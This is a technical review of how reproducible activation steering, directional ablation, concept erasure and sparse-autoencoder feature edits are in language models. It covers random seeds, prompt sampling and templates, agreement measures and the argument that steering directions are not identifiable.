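# How reproducible are steering, ablation, erasure and sparse-autoencoder edits of language models?

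## The interventions and what can vary between runs

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and passes those lists through a stack of layers, the last of which produces a probability for every possible next token. The numbers inside the stack are the model's activations. Researchers edit them while the model runs, sometimes to change its behaviour and sometimes to find out what a given pattern of activation does. Such an edit, called a representation-level intervention, changes neither the prompt nor the trained weights. If a model stops refusing harmful requests after a researcher removes a pattern, that is evidence that the pattern helps cause refusal. The strength of that evidence depends partly on whether the same thing happens when someone repeats the experiment, and repeating it can mean several things.

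Most of these edits act on the residual stream, the running vector at each token that every layer of a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) reads and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of transformers around it. If h_l is the vector on arrival at layer l, then

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l),

where F_l stands for everything the layer computes. A change to the vector at layer 12 is therefore part of the input to every layer above it, unless a later layer happens to cancel it.

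### Four edits

The simplest edit is addition, usually called steering:

h′ = h + αv.

Here v is the steering vector and α is a coefficient that sets the strength. The most common way to compute v uses contrastive prompts, two groups that differ in the target behaviour, such as harmful and harmless requests. The researcher records the activations at some layer for both groups and takes the difference in means, v = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

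Directional ablation removes a direction from the activation. With u = v/‖v‖, the same direction scaled to length one,

h′ = h − (h·u)u.

The second term is the projection of h on u, so h′ has no component left along u. This edit has no coefficient to tune. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) ran five steering methods through one code base. One of the five uses a variant that adds (μ⁻·u)u back, which sets the component along u to its average for the negative prompts instead of zero.

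Concept erasure has a more demanding aim. It looks for a map r such that no linear classifier (a weighted sum of the coordinates, compared with a threshold) can predict the concept z from r(h) any better than a constant guess could. That holds exactly when the average transformed activation is the same for every value of the concept:

E[r(h) | z] = E[r(h)] for all z.

For a concept with two values, ablating the exact difference in means already makes the average activations for the two values equal on the prompts that supplied the means, because it removes the only direction in which they differ. On new prompts, the averages are only approximately equal. Dedicated erasure algorithms differ from this ablation and from each other mainly in how they fit the erasure map and how much else they disturb.

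The last edit needs a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. (From here on, z is the SAE's code and no longer the concept label.) Each entry i of the dictionary is a feature, with an activation z_i on each token and a direction d_i, the i-th column of W_dec. To edit the feature, the researcher picks a new value z′_i and sets

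h′ = h + (z′_i − z_i)d_i.

Setting the feature's value to zero switches it off, and setting it to a large value steers towards it. Written this way, the edit keeps the part of h that the SAE failed to reconstruct. An implementation that replaces h with the decoded vector also introduces that reconstruction error. Some methods fall between SAE edits and steering. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) averages the directions of several related features at each of several layers, then adds the averages as ordinary steering vectors.

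None of the four formulas specifies where to apply the edit. In the benchmark of Siu and colleagues, one method takes a difference in means and ablates it at every token, at the input of every layer and at the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. Another takes a difference in means from multiple-choice prompts and adds it at one layer, only on tokens after the instruction. The chosen layer, strength and token positions make up the operating point, and two laboratories that use the same v can still choose different operating points.

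### What a seed decides

Programs generate random choices from a starting number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same choices. In work on interventions, a seed can be used in four places, though few pipelines have all four.

The random seed can determine which contrastive prompts are used to estimate a steering direction. To test how much this choice matters, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, drew five subsets of 24 labelled examples per concept, one per seed. Even with a fixed prompt set, the estimate may still depend on chance. LAT, one of the methods in *SteeringSafety*, pairs activations at random, regardless of their labels, and takes the main axis of variation among the differences. Because the pairing doesn't use the labels, neither does the rule for choosing which end of the axis is positive. Judging from the formulas, a new seed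 could return the same axis pointing the other way. *SteeringSafety* searches coefficients from −3 to 3, which would compensate for such a flip at a single layer.

Training also introduces random choices. A probe (a classifier trained on activations), an SAE and a direction learned by gradient descent all start from initial weights, often random, and see their data in some order. With long enough training, a regularised linear probe reaches the same best solution from any start, but an SAE has many solutions of similar quality, so these choices can affect which one it reaches.

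A search over hyperparameters (settings the researcher chooses instead of fitting, such as layer and strength) may also start from a random point, but a grid search does not. Siu and colleagues try every second layer between the 25th and 80th percentile of depth with each integer coefficient. They discard settings that change the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much, then keep the one with the best validation score. This procedure picks the same setting every time it is run on the same data.

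Decoding turns the model's probabilities into text. Sampled decoding draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, argmax P(t | context), with no random draw.

When an intervention combines a difference in means over a fixed prompt set with a grid search and greedy decoding, the random seed has no effect. Running it with five seeds gives five identical numbers and a standard deviation of zero. That zero is correct, but it doesn't show whether the finding would hold for new prompts or a retrained model. *Fusion Steering* (2025) uses greedy decoding to guarantee one reproducible output per configuration, so that any difference between outputs comes from the steering. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) gives greedy decoding as the reason for reporting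 no variance across seeds. The random steps it lists are a simulated baseline for chance overlap and two sets of control experiments on randomly chosen neurons, all of which are part of the comparisons rather than the intervention.

Measuring some other uncertainty is more useful than reporting standard deviations of zero for greedy decoding. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) does this with a bootstrap, which redraws the test examples with replacement many times and recomputes the score each time. The 95% intervals were about ±6 percentage points on test sets of 229 and 254 questions, and ±3 or less on sets of more than 1,200. The steering method scored higher than unsteered decoding on every dataset, but the intervals were wide compared with the differences between methods, so the greedy results could not establish that it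 was better.

Greedy decoding can also give different outputs between runs. It is deterministic when the weights, prompt, decoding settings and numerical environment are fixed, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), but the numerical environment can change. Computers round when they add, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which changes with how the software groups its work. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, after which the texts diverge. Experiments in *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) compared greedy outputs of 128 tokens. An identical rerun changed none of 60 outputs, but processing the prompts in batches of four changed 104 of 150, and checking four drafted tokens at a time changed 90 of 150.

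Different text does not necessarily mean different behaviour. *Projected Distillation* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), attributes the same effect in its appendix to how an inference server batches requests, and describes the resulting variation in scores as small. But running the steered model in one batch layout and the unsteered model in another still adds a difference unrelated to the steering vector.

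### Four sources of variation

It helps to distinguish the seed, the prompt set, the hyperparameters and the trained model itself, but changing the seed may also change one of the others. If a seed only selects which contrastive prompts to use, then "variance across seeds" is variance across prompt sets drawn from one pool. It does little to show how results would vary with prompts written by somebody else. Run-to-run variance, the spread of results when the same procedure is repeated with only the seed changed, therefore means something different in each pipeline, and readers have to check what the seed affected.

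Yang and colleagues give a good example of how to isolate one source of variation. They vary the subset seed across five values while fixing the initialisation seed at 42, the steering strength at a value chosen beforehand, and the 20 test prompts per concept. Their other generation tests sample text at random, but this one uses greedy decoding to keep generation noise out of the comparison. They also state that their other error bars come from resampling concepts and leave out the noise from training seeds, generation and judging.

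Hyperparameters include choices that many papers barely mention. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) describes some that researchers make before computing a steering vector. They may take activations from the prompt alone, the prompt with an answer, or the answer alone, and may read them at the last token or average them over the whole sequence. This gives six possible vectors from the same examples. Siu and colleagues found that some of the original papers and code behind their five methods did not fully specify how to run them, so they had to fill the gaps with reasonable choices that another team might have made differently.

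Intervention studies vary the trained model less than any other source of variation, because retraining a language model is expensive. Fine-tuning gives some idea of how much retraining might matter. Three runs in *Projected Distillation* that differed only in training seed scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on a mathematics test, while repeated sampling from any one fixed model typically moved the score by about 0.006. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found a much smaller gap, with changes to the initial weights and the order of the data producing a spread roughly twice the error bar usually quoted. Its argument for running the extra seeds also applies to interventions, because the spread among runs in which nothing of interest changed is the null distribution from which any claimed effect has to be distinguished.

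Changing the decoding seed tends to affect results less than other sources of variation. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a study of language-model agents, repeated a subset of its runs with three decoding seeds and found a standard deviation in accuracy of at most 0.0044. Resampling the prompt templates gave a 95% interval of ±0.09 to ±0.10. None of these three papers is about steering, so the ratios may not transfer, but they suggest that the easiest seed to vary is often the least informative.

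### When do two runs agree?

Two runs can agree on the object (they find the same vector or SAE feature), on the effect (the edit changes behaviour by the same amount), or only on the conclusion the researcher draws. Papers on reproducibility often measure one of these kinds of agreement but make claims about another.

For vectors, the usual measure of agreement on the object is cosine similarity,

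cos(v, w) = v·w / (‖v‖‖w‖),

which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. There is a concrete way to read it. If a second run yields a vector w with cosine 0.6 to v, steering with w at the same strength delivers 60% of the intended push along v, plus a push of 80% of the full strength in directions perpendicular to v. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the cosine serves to decide how many prompts are enough. Each of 25 trials takes a random subset of prompt pairs, computes the difference in means and compares it with a reference vector from 500 pairs. The subsets come out of the same 500 pairs, so the cosine must reach 1 as they grow. Two vectors from separate sets of prompts would be a harder test.

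For sets, such as the features that two runs select, the measure is Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. Two lists of 50 features with 25 in common have an overlap of 25/75, or one third. Cosine and Jaccard can give conflicting results for the same runs. Saadatinia and colleagues redrew the contrastive prompts with two seeds and rebuilt their links between SAE features each time. For toxicity, the links overlapped by 0.77 and the resulting vectors had a cosine of 0.90. For sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe), the links overlapped less, at 0.58, but the vectors were closer, at 0.97. This can happen because averaging many feature directions makes the vector less sensitive to which links are included.

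Agreement on the effect calls for a spread. For n runs with results x_i and mean x̄, the standard deviation across runs is

s = √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² / (n − 1)).

*Topological Steering* (2026) reports gains between 0.0075 and 0.0127 across five seeds, with the data split and hyperparameters held fixed. The gain was positive for every seed, with a mean of 0.0092 and a standard deviation of 0.0022, about a quarter of the mean. The experimenters selected the configuration before running these seeds, so the spread excludes any variation that repeating the search would add.

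Cohen's d expresses a difference between two conditions in units of spread: d = (x̄₁ − x̄₂)/s, with s now the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. Everything hangs on which spread goes underneath. Saadatinia and colleagues varied their selection thresholds and saw the reduction in toxicity move by at most 0.044 over most of the range. They called this indistinguishable from no change because the standard deviation across individual prompts was about 0.20 on the smaller of their two models, which makes d about 0.2. That seems too generous. The 0.044 is a shift between means over 50 to 100 prompts, whose standard error would be nearer 0.02 or 0.03, and it takes the reduction from 0.051 to 0.095, almost double. Dividing by their standard deviation across the two prompt draws, 0.011, would give a d of 4. (That figure comes from a run at a different strength and rests on two draws, so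 it is a rough comparison at best.)

No statistic measures agreement on the conclusion, since that depends on what the researcher claims. An invented example, with an original run and three further runs, shows how runs can agree at one level but not another. In the original run, a laboratory finds a vector in layer 12 and subtracts it. Apologies fall from 80% of replies to 20%. As a control, the laboratory subtracts a random vector of the same length, which lowers them only to 75%. It concludes that layer 12 contains a direction whose subtraction reduces apologies far more than subtracting an arbitrary direction does.

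| Run | Cosine with first vector | Apologies after the edit | Apologies after the random vector | What recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 20% | 75% | |
| Second | 0.99 | 74% | 75% | the object only |
| Third | 0.05 | 20% | 22% | the effect only |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 50% | 75% | the conclusion only |

In the second run, the search produced a much smaller coefficient, so the same vector had almost no effect. In the third, the coefficient was so large that any vector of that length would garble the replies, including any apologies. The fourth run produced an almost perpendicular vector with half the effect. The laboratory's conclusion still holds after that result, but a stronger claim, that the first vector is the only apology direction, would not. If the direction is not identifiable, meaning that the observable data do not uniquely determine it, more reruns cannot establish the stronger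 claim.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) reports a case close to the fourth run. Its method splits a steering vector into component concepts, and with a second seed it returned a different number of vectors, some of them broader or narrower than before. The same families of concepts reappeared, including hacking, explosives and trafficking for a safety dataset. The main comparison also held, with the component vectors scoring higher on concept extraction than the plain difference in means for every model and layer tested.

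## Proofs that different directions can have the same effect

Two runs can return different vectors because the estimate is noisy, which more prompts can fix, or because the direction is not identifiable. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that no steering vector is identifiable, because infinitely many vectors in other directions produce the same outputs.

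### The null-space argument

Their proof concerns the logits, the scores (one for each token in the vocabulary) that a model converts into probabilities. Let o(h) be the logits that result from activation h at the steered layer. For a small push αv,

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv.

Here J is the Jacobian, a table of derivatives with one row per token and one column per coordinate of the activation. It records how much each logit changes when each coordinate changes slightly. Now suppose that some non-zero vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0. Such vectors make up the null space of J. Then

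J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ change the logits equally. The same holds for v + βv₀ with any number β, which gives infinitely many vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath illustrate this with three coordinates and two outputs, where J copies the first two coordinates and ignores the third. Steering with (1, 2, 0) or with (1, 2, 50) then gives the same result.

The algebra is correct, but the proof requires a nonzero v₀ in the null space of J. That space has d − rank(J) dimensions, where d is the width of the activation, and the rank cannot exceed the smaller of d and the vocabulary size. A vocabulary smaller than d would guarantee a null space, but real vocabularies are much larger. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has about 128,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so the shape of its J does not guarantee a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that the rank could in theory equal d, but rely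 on the effective rank, which leaves out directions that J shrinks below some threshold. A direction with a weak effect does not satisfy the proof, which requires Jv₀ to be exactly zero.

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact Jacobians for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 text samples. The condition number, which is the ratio of a layer's largest stretch factor to its smallest, was between about 100 and 1,000 in the middle layers and up to about a million elsewhere. A layer with a null space would have an infinite condition number, so neither these layers nor a chain of them loses any direction completely.

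The same Jacobians also make the null-space idea attractive, because their effective rank from the first layer to the last was only about 7 out of 4,096. But Fernando and Guitchounts calculate effective rank from each direction's share of the total squared stretching, so a few strong directions can dominate it. A map that stretches one direction by 100 and another by 1 has an effective rank of 1.001, although both directions reach the output. So most directions in Llama are weak compared with a few strong ones, and a large enough coefficient would make the weak directions' effects visible.

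There are some exact exceptions. Llama rescales the final vector to a standard length just before computing the logits, so a push that changes only the vector's length has no effect, apart from that of a tiny constant in the rescaling. Each prompt has one such direction, which differs from prompt to prompt. GPT-2 and similar models subtract the average of the coordinates every time a layer reads the residual stream, so adding the same number to every coordinate has no effect at any layer or strength, on any prompt. Llama and Qwen do not subtract the average.

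The null space depends on the prompt, but researchers apply the same steering vector to many prompts. For v and v + v₀ to have the same effect on all of them, v₀ has to be in the null space for every prompt. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) accounts for this by using a definition based on the average of JᵀJ over inputs. Since v₀ᵀE[JᵀJ]v₀ = E‖Jv₀‖², v₀ is in the null space of the average only if Jv₀ = 0 on essentially every input.

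Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that prompts share a null space, and their evidence for its size is weak. They estimate it from the covariance of activations over 200 prompts, which can't have a rank above 200 for any model. Covariance also measures where activations vary, while the proof is about what later layers respond to. The percentages they print, 94.3% for Llama and 86.1% for Qwen, are also wrong. At the ranks they report, their formula, (d − rank)/d, gives 98.6% and 93.2%. The printed figures match the formula if d is replaced with 1,000.

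### Do the experiments show equivalent directions?

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a steering vector v as the difference in mean activations over 50 pairs of contrastive prompts at a middle layer. They then added a random perpendicular unit vector v⊥ and compared the trait scores of texts steered with v and with v + v⊥. Over ten random seeds, the average size of Cohen's d stayed below 0.2, which by convention is negligible.

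Venkatesh and Kurapath tested random vectors perpendicular to v, which need not lie in the null space of J, and they acknowledge that they did not compute that null space. The result also depends on the length of v, which they do not report. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 to a v of length 10 gives a vector with cosine 0.995 to the original, so nobody would expect the text to change. If v has length 1, the cosine drops to 0.71 and the test is more demanding.

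Even then, v + v⊥ contains all of v. The simplest explanation for the similar scores is that v alone produces the effect on the trait. We would expect the same result if there were a single true formality direction. Evidence against a single direction would require a vector that contains little or none of v but steers equally well.

Adding v⊥ considerably changed the next-token logits, which are a more direct measure of its effect. In this comparison, Venkatesh and Kurapath made v⊥ as long as v. For formality in Qwen, adding v to the unsteered model moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding v⊥ on top moved them by another 40.9. Across both models and all five traits, the second distance was between 0.54 and 1.05 times the first.

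They cite a different ratio as reassurance. The distance between the logits under v and under v + v⊥ was only 0.47 to 0.73 of the distance between the logits under v and under a random vector of equal length. But the random vector replaces v, so the second distance includes the effect of removing v as well as the effect of adding a random vector. If these effects are unrelated, their combined size is roughly the square root of the sum of their squares. For formality in Qwen, that predicts √(43.7² + 40.9²) = 59.9, and the measured distance was 57.8. The same calculation comes within about 7% of the measurement in nine of the ten cases and within 15% in the other. Adding an ordinary random vector to v, with no special relation to the null space, would therefore give about the same ratios as adding v⊥.

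Venkatesh and Kurapath explain why the scores barely change when the logits do. They compare v to a steady wind and the random part to turbulence, which may carry similar energy but does not push towards any particular trait. This is plausible, but it is inconsistent with their original claim of equivalence, which by their definition requires identical outputs for every prompt and strength. They can still claim that a score for one trait cannot distinguish the two vectors.

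That weaker claim is easy to prove, even if J has no null space. Suppose an experiment measures the expected trait score on each of 100 test prompts. A small change δ to the steering vector changes score i by about g_i·δ, where g_i is the gradient of that score. The 100 gradients span at most 100 dimensions, so the vector can change in at least 3,996 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions without altering any of the scores, to first order. The changed vectors might have different effects on another prompt or on a measure of fluency, but researchers usually judge a steering vector by a limited set of scores, which cannot determine its direction.

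In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared two vectors that do point in different directions. One was the difference in means, and the other was the first principal component, the main axis of variation in the same data. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the trait scores were similar. Without more information, this could mean that very different directions steer equally well, or that neither vector steers much.

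The first reading is demanding because the two vectors have a cosine of −0.54. Suppose both have length one and the score responds linearly. The second vector is then −0.54 times the first vector, v, plus 0.84 times a perpendicular unit vector. To match v's effect, the perpendicular part has to cancel the opposite effect of the −0.54 part and also produce the full effect of v, so per unit of length it must be 1.83 times as effective as v. That is possible, but two weak effects would explain the same scores without any coincidence.

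The unsteered score would help to decide between these readings. Venkatesh and Kurapath show it only as the zero-strength point on a plot of score against strength, though their logit comparison also has an unsteered condition. Their effect sizes all compare one steered text with another, so they would also be small if steering did nothing. There are also signs that the scores are unreliable. An earlier version, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, reports that orthogonal perturbations had 95–100% of the original efficacy, but random perpendicular vectors used alone also scored in that range. Any two vectors look equivalent if both leave the score at its ceiling, and Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute some near-zero correlations to a ceiling in the scores.

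Most differences between v and v + v⊥ were small on new topics and genres, but on the original kind of prompt d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to higher variance in the classifier that scores these traits. However, d is the difference divided by the spread, so extra variance should usually make it smaller. A d of 0.7 looks more like a real difference between the two vectors' effects.

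*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) gives better evidence that fitted linear objects can differ and still do the same job. It studies maps that predict GPT-2 Small's final output from a middle-layer activation. Compressing an unrestricted map to 64 dimensions raised its error by 54%, but a map trained with only 64 dimensions came within 7% of the unrestricted one, so training had found a different solution of similar quality. The closest evidence for steering vectors comes from varying the prompt template. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, all seven prompt types had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly best.

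### Fitting an algorithm to a network

The same difficulty arises when researchers make the stronger claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm and that a certain part of its activations holds one of the algorithm's variables. In the theory of causal abstraction, this is true if changing that part of the activations has the same effect as changing the variable.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a way to search for such a match. One of the paper's tasks is to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. A natural algorithm computes two variables, "left pair equal" and "right pair equal", and compares them.

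To test it, DAS uses two inputs. Take A, A, B, B as the base and A, B, C, C as the source. The answer for the base is "true", since both pairs are equal. If the algorithm's left variable now takes its value from the source, where the left pair is unequal, the answer becomes "false". DAS makes the corresponding change in the network:

1. It runs both inputs and multiplies their activations at one layer by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates (or reflects) the coordinates.
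2. It copies the coordinates assigned to the left variable from the source to the base.
3. It reverses the rotation and lets the network finish.

With the network frozen, gradient descent adjusts R so that the network's answers match the algorithm's. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which they match. In a network with 16 neurons per layer, Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 1.00 at the first layer, while a search over groups of individual neurons reached only 0.60. These results were measured on training data and are the best of three seeds for R, so they don't show how often the search for R succeeds.

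A perfect IIA can have more than one interpretation. In a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another, Geiger and colleagues used DAS to find a subspace for "this word entails that word" with an IIA of 1.00. A further search split the subspace almost perfectly into two parts, each of which encoded the identity of one word. The researchers concluded that the model stored the two words there rather than the relation between them.

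They also tried DAS on untrained random networks. It did no better than chance in small ones, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. With enough random structure to search, DAS could find some that behaved as required.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, extended this by allowing any invertible function in place of R. They proved that, under a few conditions, every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves the task. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that some activation at each layer can produce each output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.

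The proof assumes that each input has its own activation, so a flexible enough function can identify the input and write the value of any variable into the chosen coordinates. After a swap, the function's inverse can send the new combination to some activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The match may therefore come entirely from the function. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting, and their theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a function or that the function will work on new inputs.

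In practice they often found one. They tested Pythia language models on a task where the model must name which of two people receives something. The candidate algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. With a flexible map, IIA reached 100% even on randomly initialised models, which cannot do the task. With linear maps, IIA was close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and it rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. In the equality task, linear maps performed much worse at the third layer than at the first, but this difference disappeared with flexible maps. A researcher's conclusion about where a variable is stored can therefore depend on the kind of map used.

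Sutter and colleagues repeated the language-model test on five versions of Pythia-410m that differed in training seed. The flexible map aligned perfectly in three. A fourth model never learned the task. The fifth did, but they found no good alignment for it, which they attribute to poor training of the map. This is quite possible, because the IIA in their runs often stayed low for a long time and then jumped. If they had stopped such a run before the jump, they would have concluded that the algorithm was absent.

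The most useful control was to test on new names. In the original test, training and test sentences were different but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, the flexible map failed on the random Pythia-410m but still worked perfectly on the trained one, where the linear map also did reasonably well. The flexible map's high score on the random model therefore seems to have depended on names it had already seen. Running more seeds with the old names would probably have reproduced the same misleading result.

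I don't think the theorem is a direct objection to steering and ablation, since both use linear edits and the linear maps did not fit random models. It applies more strongly to interventions that researchers learn by training a flexible network.

### Many explanations of one small network

Restricting the set of maps does not guarantee uniqueness either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. Their first example network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

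They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR correctly after everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to assign every neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found 536 on average. They also worked in the reverse order, picking two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could hold the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms had perfect matches by IIA, 159 in total.

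These explanations all describe the same trained network, so differences in training cannot explain why there are several. Some may differ only slightly, and the counts depend on how finely one divides the possibilities. But Méloux and colleagues consider most of the explanations incompatible, because they involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

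Larger networks had more explanations. The median network had 38 circuit interpretations with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and their neurons. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, though the decline levelled off after four gates. Nobody can count explanations this way in a large language model, so whether the problem grows or shrinks at that scale is unknown.

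Méloux and colleagues also ask whether uniqueness matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so reliably. Uniqueness matters more to a researcher who claims that the network computes XOR in one way and not another, since both explanations would have passed these tests.

### What non-uniqueness predicts about repeated runs

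Even when many vectors have the same effect, repeated runs may return the same one, depending on how the procedure chooses among them. A difference in means is a fixed formula, so it converges to a single vector as the number of prompts from one source grows, even if many other vectors would steer equally well. Agreement between such runs shows that the formula is stable, but it is not evidence that the direction is unique.

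A vector learned by gradient descent, by contrast, can keep part of its random starting value. Suppose that the loss depends on v only through Jv, with the same J throughout. Each gradient step is then perpendicular to the null space of J, so plain gradient descent never changes the part of v that lies in it. If two runs learn the same part outside the null space, and the parts left over from their random starts are just as long and unrelated to each other, the two vectors will have a cosine of only 0.5 and exactly the same effect. The proof therefore predicts that vectors trained from random starts should vary between runs much more than their effects do. Starting every run from zero removes this source of variation.

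These proofs don't predict that effects will vary between runs. When two runs steer by different amounts on the same prompts, something else must be the cause, such as a failed search or a different coefficient. But vectors that score the same on one set of prompts may score differently on new ones.

The proof also covers only addition, not directional ablation. Ablating v changes the logits by about −(h·v)Jv/‖v‖². Suppose v₀ is in the null space, is perpendicular to v and has the same length, and h has no component along v₀. Adding v + v₀ then has the same effect as adding v, but ablating v + v₀ changes the logits by only half as much as ablating v, because ‖v + v₀‖² is twice ‖v‖². Two laboratories that find different directions for refusal could therefore get the same results from steering but ablation effects that differ by a factor of two.

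## Steering with resampled prompt sets

A difference in means approaches a fixed vector as the sample of prompts grows. Let d_i be the difference in activation between the two halves of contrastive pair i. Over all the pairs that a source could supply, these differences have mean μ and total variance T, the sum of the variances of the coordinates. A sample of n pairs gives the steering vector v = μ + e, where the error e has an expected squared length of T/n.

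Suppose a second laboratory draws its own n pairs and gets w. The two errors are independent, so v·w averages ‖μ‖², while the squared length of either vector averages ‖μ‖² + T/n. Therefore

cos(v, w) ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + T/n) = 1/(1 + r/n), with r = T/‖μ‖².

The ratio r measures how scattered the individual pairs are around their average, and it equals the number of pairs at which the expected cosine between two laboratories' vectors reaches one half. With r = 50, the two vectors should have a cosine of about 0.50 if each laboratory uses 50 pairs, 0.83 with 250 and 0.95 with 1,000. Each vector is closer to μ than to the other vector, because the comparison with μ includes only one vector's error. The expected cosine with μ is 1/√(1 + r/n), or 0.71 at 50 pairs.

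The error also makes the vector longer. At n = r, v is about 1.4 times as long as μ, and nearly all of the excess lies in directions perpendicular to μ. At a given coefficient, a vector from a small sample therefore pushes activations along μ as far on average as one from a large sample, but pushes them further in irrelevant directions. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports results that fit this. As the number of contrastive examples grew, the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank, but steering improved. Vectors from small sets worked best at low coefficients, while vectors from larger sets kept improving as the coefficient rose and degraded the text only at higher coefficients.

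The calculation assumes that both laboratories draw entirely new prompts. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves a similar result for a design that keeps the concept examples fixed and redraws only the N examples they are compared with. The variance of the vector then falls as 1/N. But the fixed examples contribute the same error to every run, so the measured variance can approach zero while the vector still differs from μ.

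Real behaviours can be much less scattered than r = 50. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that redrawing 200 to 500 training samples gave vectors with cosines above 0.99. For independent draws, a cosine of 0.99 means an r of about 2 at 200 samples and about 5 at 500. Repeated draws from one dataset share some samples, which raises the cosine, so the true r may be somewhat higher. With 5 to 30 samples, the vectors varied so much that Braun and colleagues could no longer see differences between prompt formats. This fits the formula, which for r = 5 gives cosines of 0.50 at 5 samples and 0.86 at 30.

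### Changing the template

If two laboratories format their prompts differently, more data will not make their steering vectors fully agree. The vectors converge to different means, μ_A and μ_B, so the cosine between them approaches cos(μ_A, μ_B) instead of 1.

Braun and colleagues measured this gap for seven prompt types, using 36 multiple-choice datasets that each test for one behaviour. The types differ in whether the prompt already ends with an answer, opens with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and includes five worked examples. The eighth possible combination, with none of these features, would make positive and negative prompts identical. For each type and dataset, they computed a steering vector from 250 samples at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-chat and tested it on 500 others. All test prompts used the same format.

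Steering vectors computed from the same samples with different templates had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. At this sample size, redrawing the samples would have kept the cosine similarity near 0.99, so almost all of the disagreement came from the template. A laboratory that reran its own pipeline with five seeds would not have detected this disagreement.

The effects of steering varied much less across templates than the vectors did. Braun and colleagues measured how much steering raised the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour relative to the logit of the other answer. The average increase was similar for all seven templates, and a dataset that responded well under one tended to respond well under the others. Within each dataset, however, the results were erratic. Steering moved about a third of all test samples in the wrong direction, from 3% on the best dataset to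 50% on the worst.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues had already found both patterns in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), the source of the logit measure. The success of steering depended mainly on the target behaviour, and many individual samples moved the wrong way. The average effect over test prompts can therefore be similar from run to run and still poorly predict the vector's effect on a new prompt.

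Braun and colleagues did not test whether any template was significantly better than the others. They argue that small training samples hide the difference and that resampling is redundant with large ones. This is true of resampling the training data, but the 36 datasets are themselves a sample of behaviours. Resampling the datasets would show whether a template's advantage is likely to carry over to a new behaviour.

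Prompt sets can differ in their cues as well as their templates. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors built from four kinds of cue. On Gemma-3 12B, three of the vectors had pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82, and the fourth did not align with them. However, the vectors came from different layers, and even the three that aligned ranged from layer 12 to layer 41. When the experimenters rebuilt difference-in-means vectors for each cue at one middle layer, the average cosine was 0.88. Some of the apparent effect of the prompts may therefore have come from the difference in layers.

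### Which behaviours give a usable vector?

Two measurements on the training activations predicted how well steering would work. One is directional agreement, the cosine between the steering vector and each pair's difference d_i. The differences mostly pointed the same way as the vector on the six datasets where steering worked best, but they were widely scattered on the six where it worked worst, and some were perpendicular to the vector.

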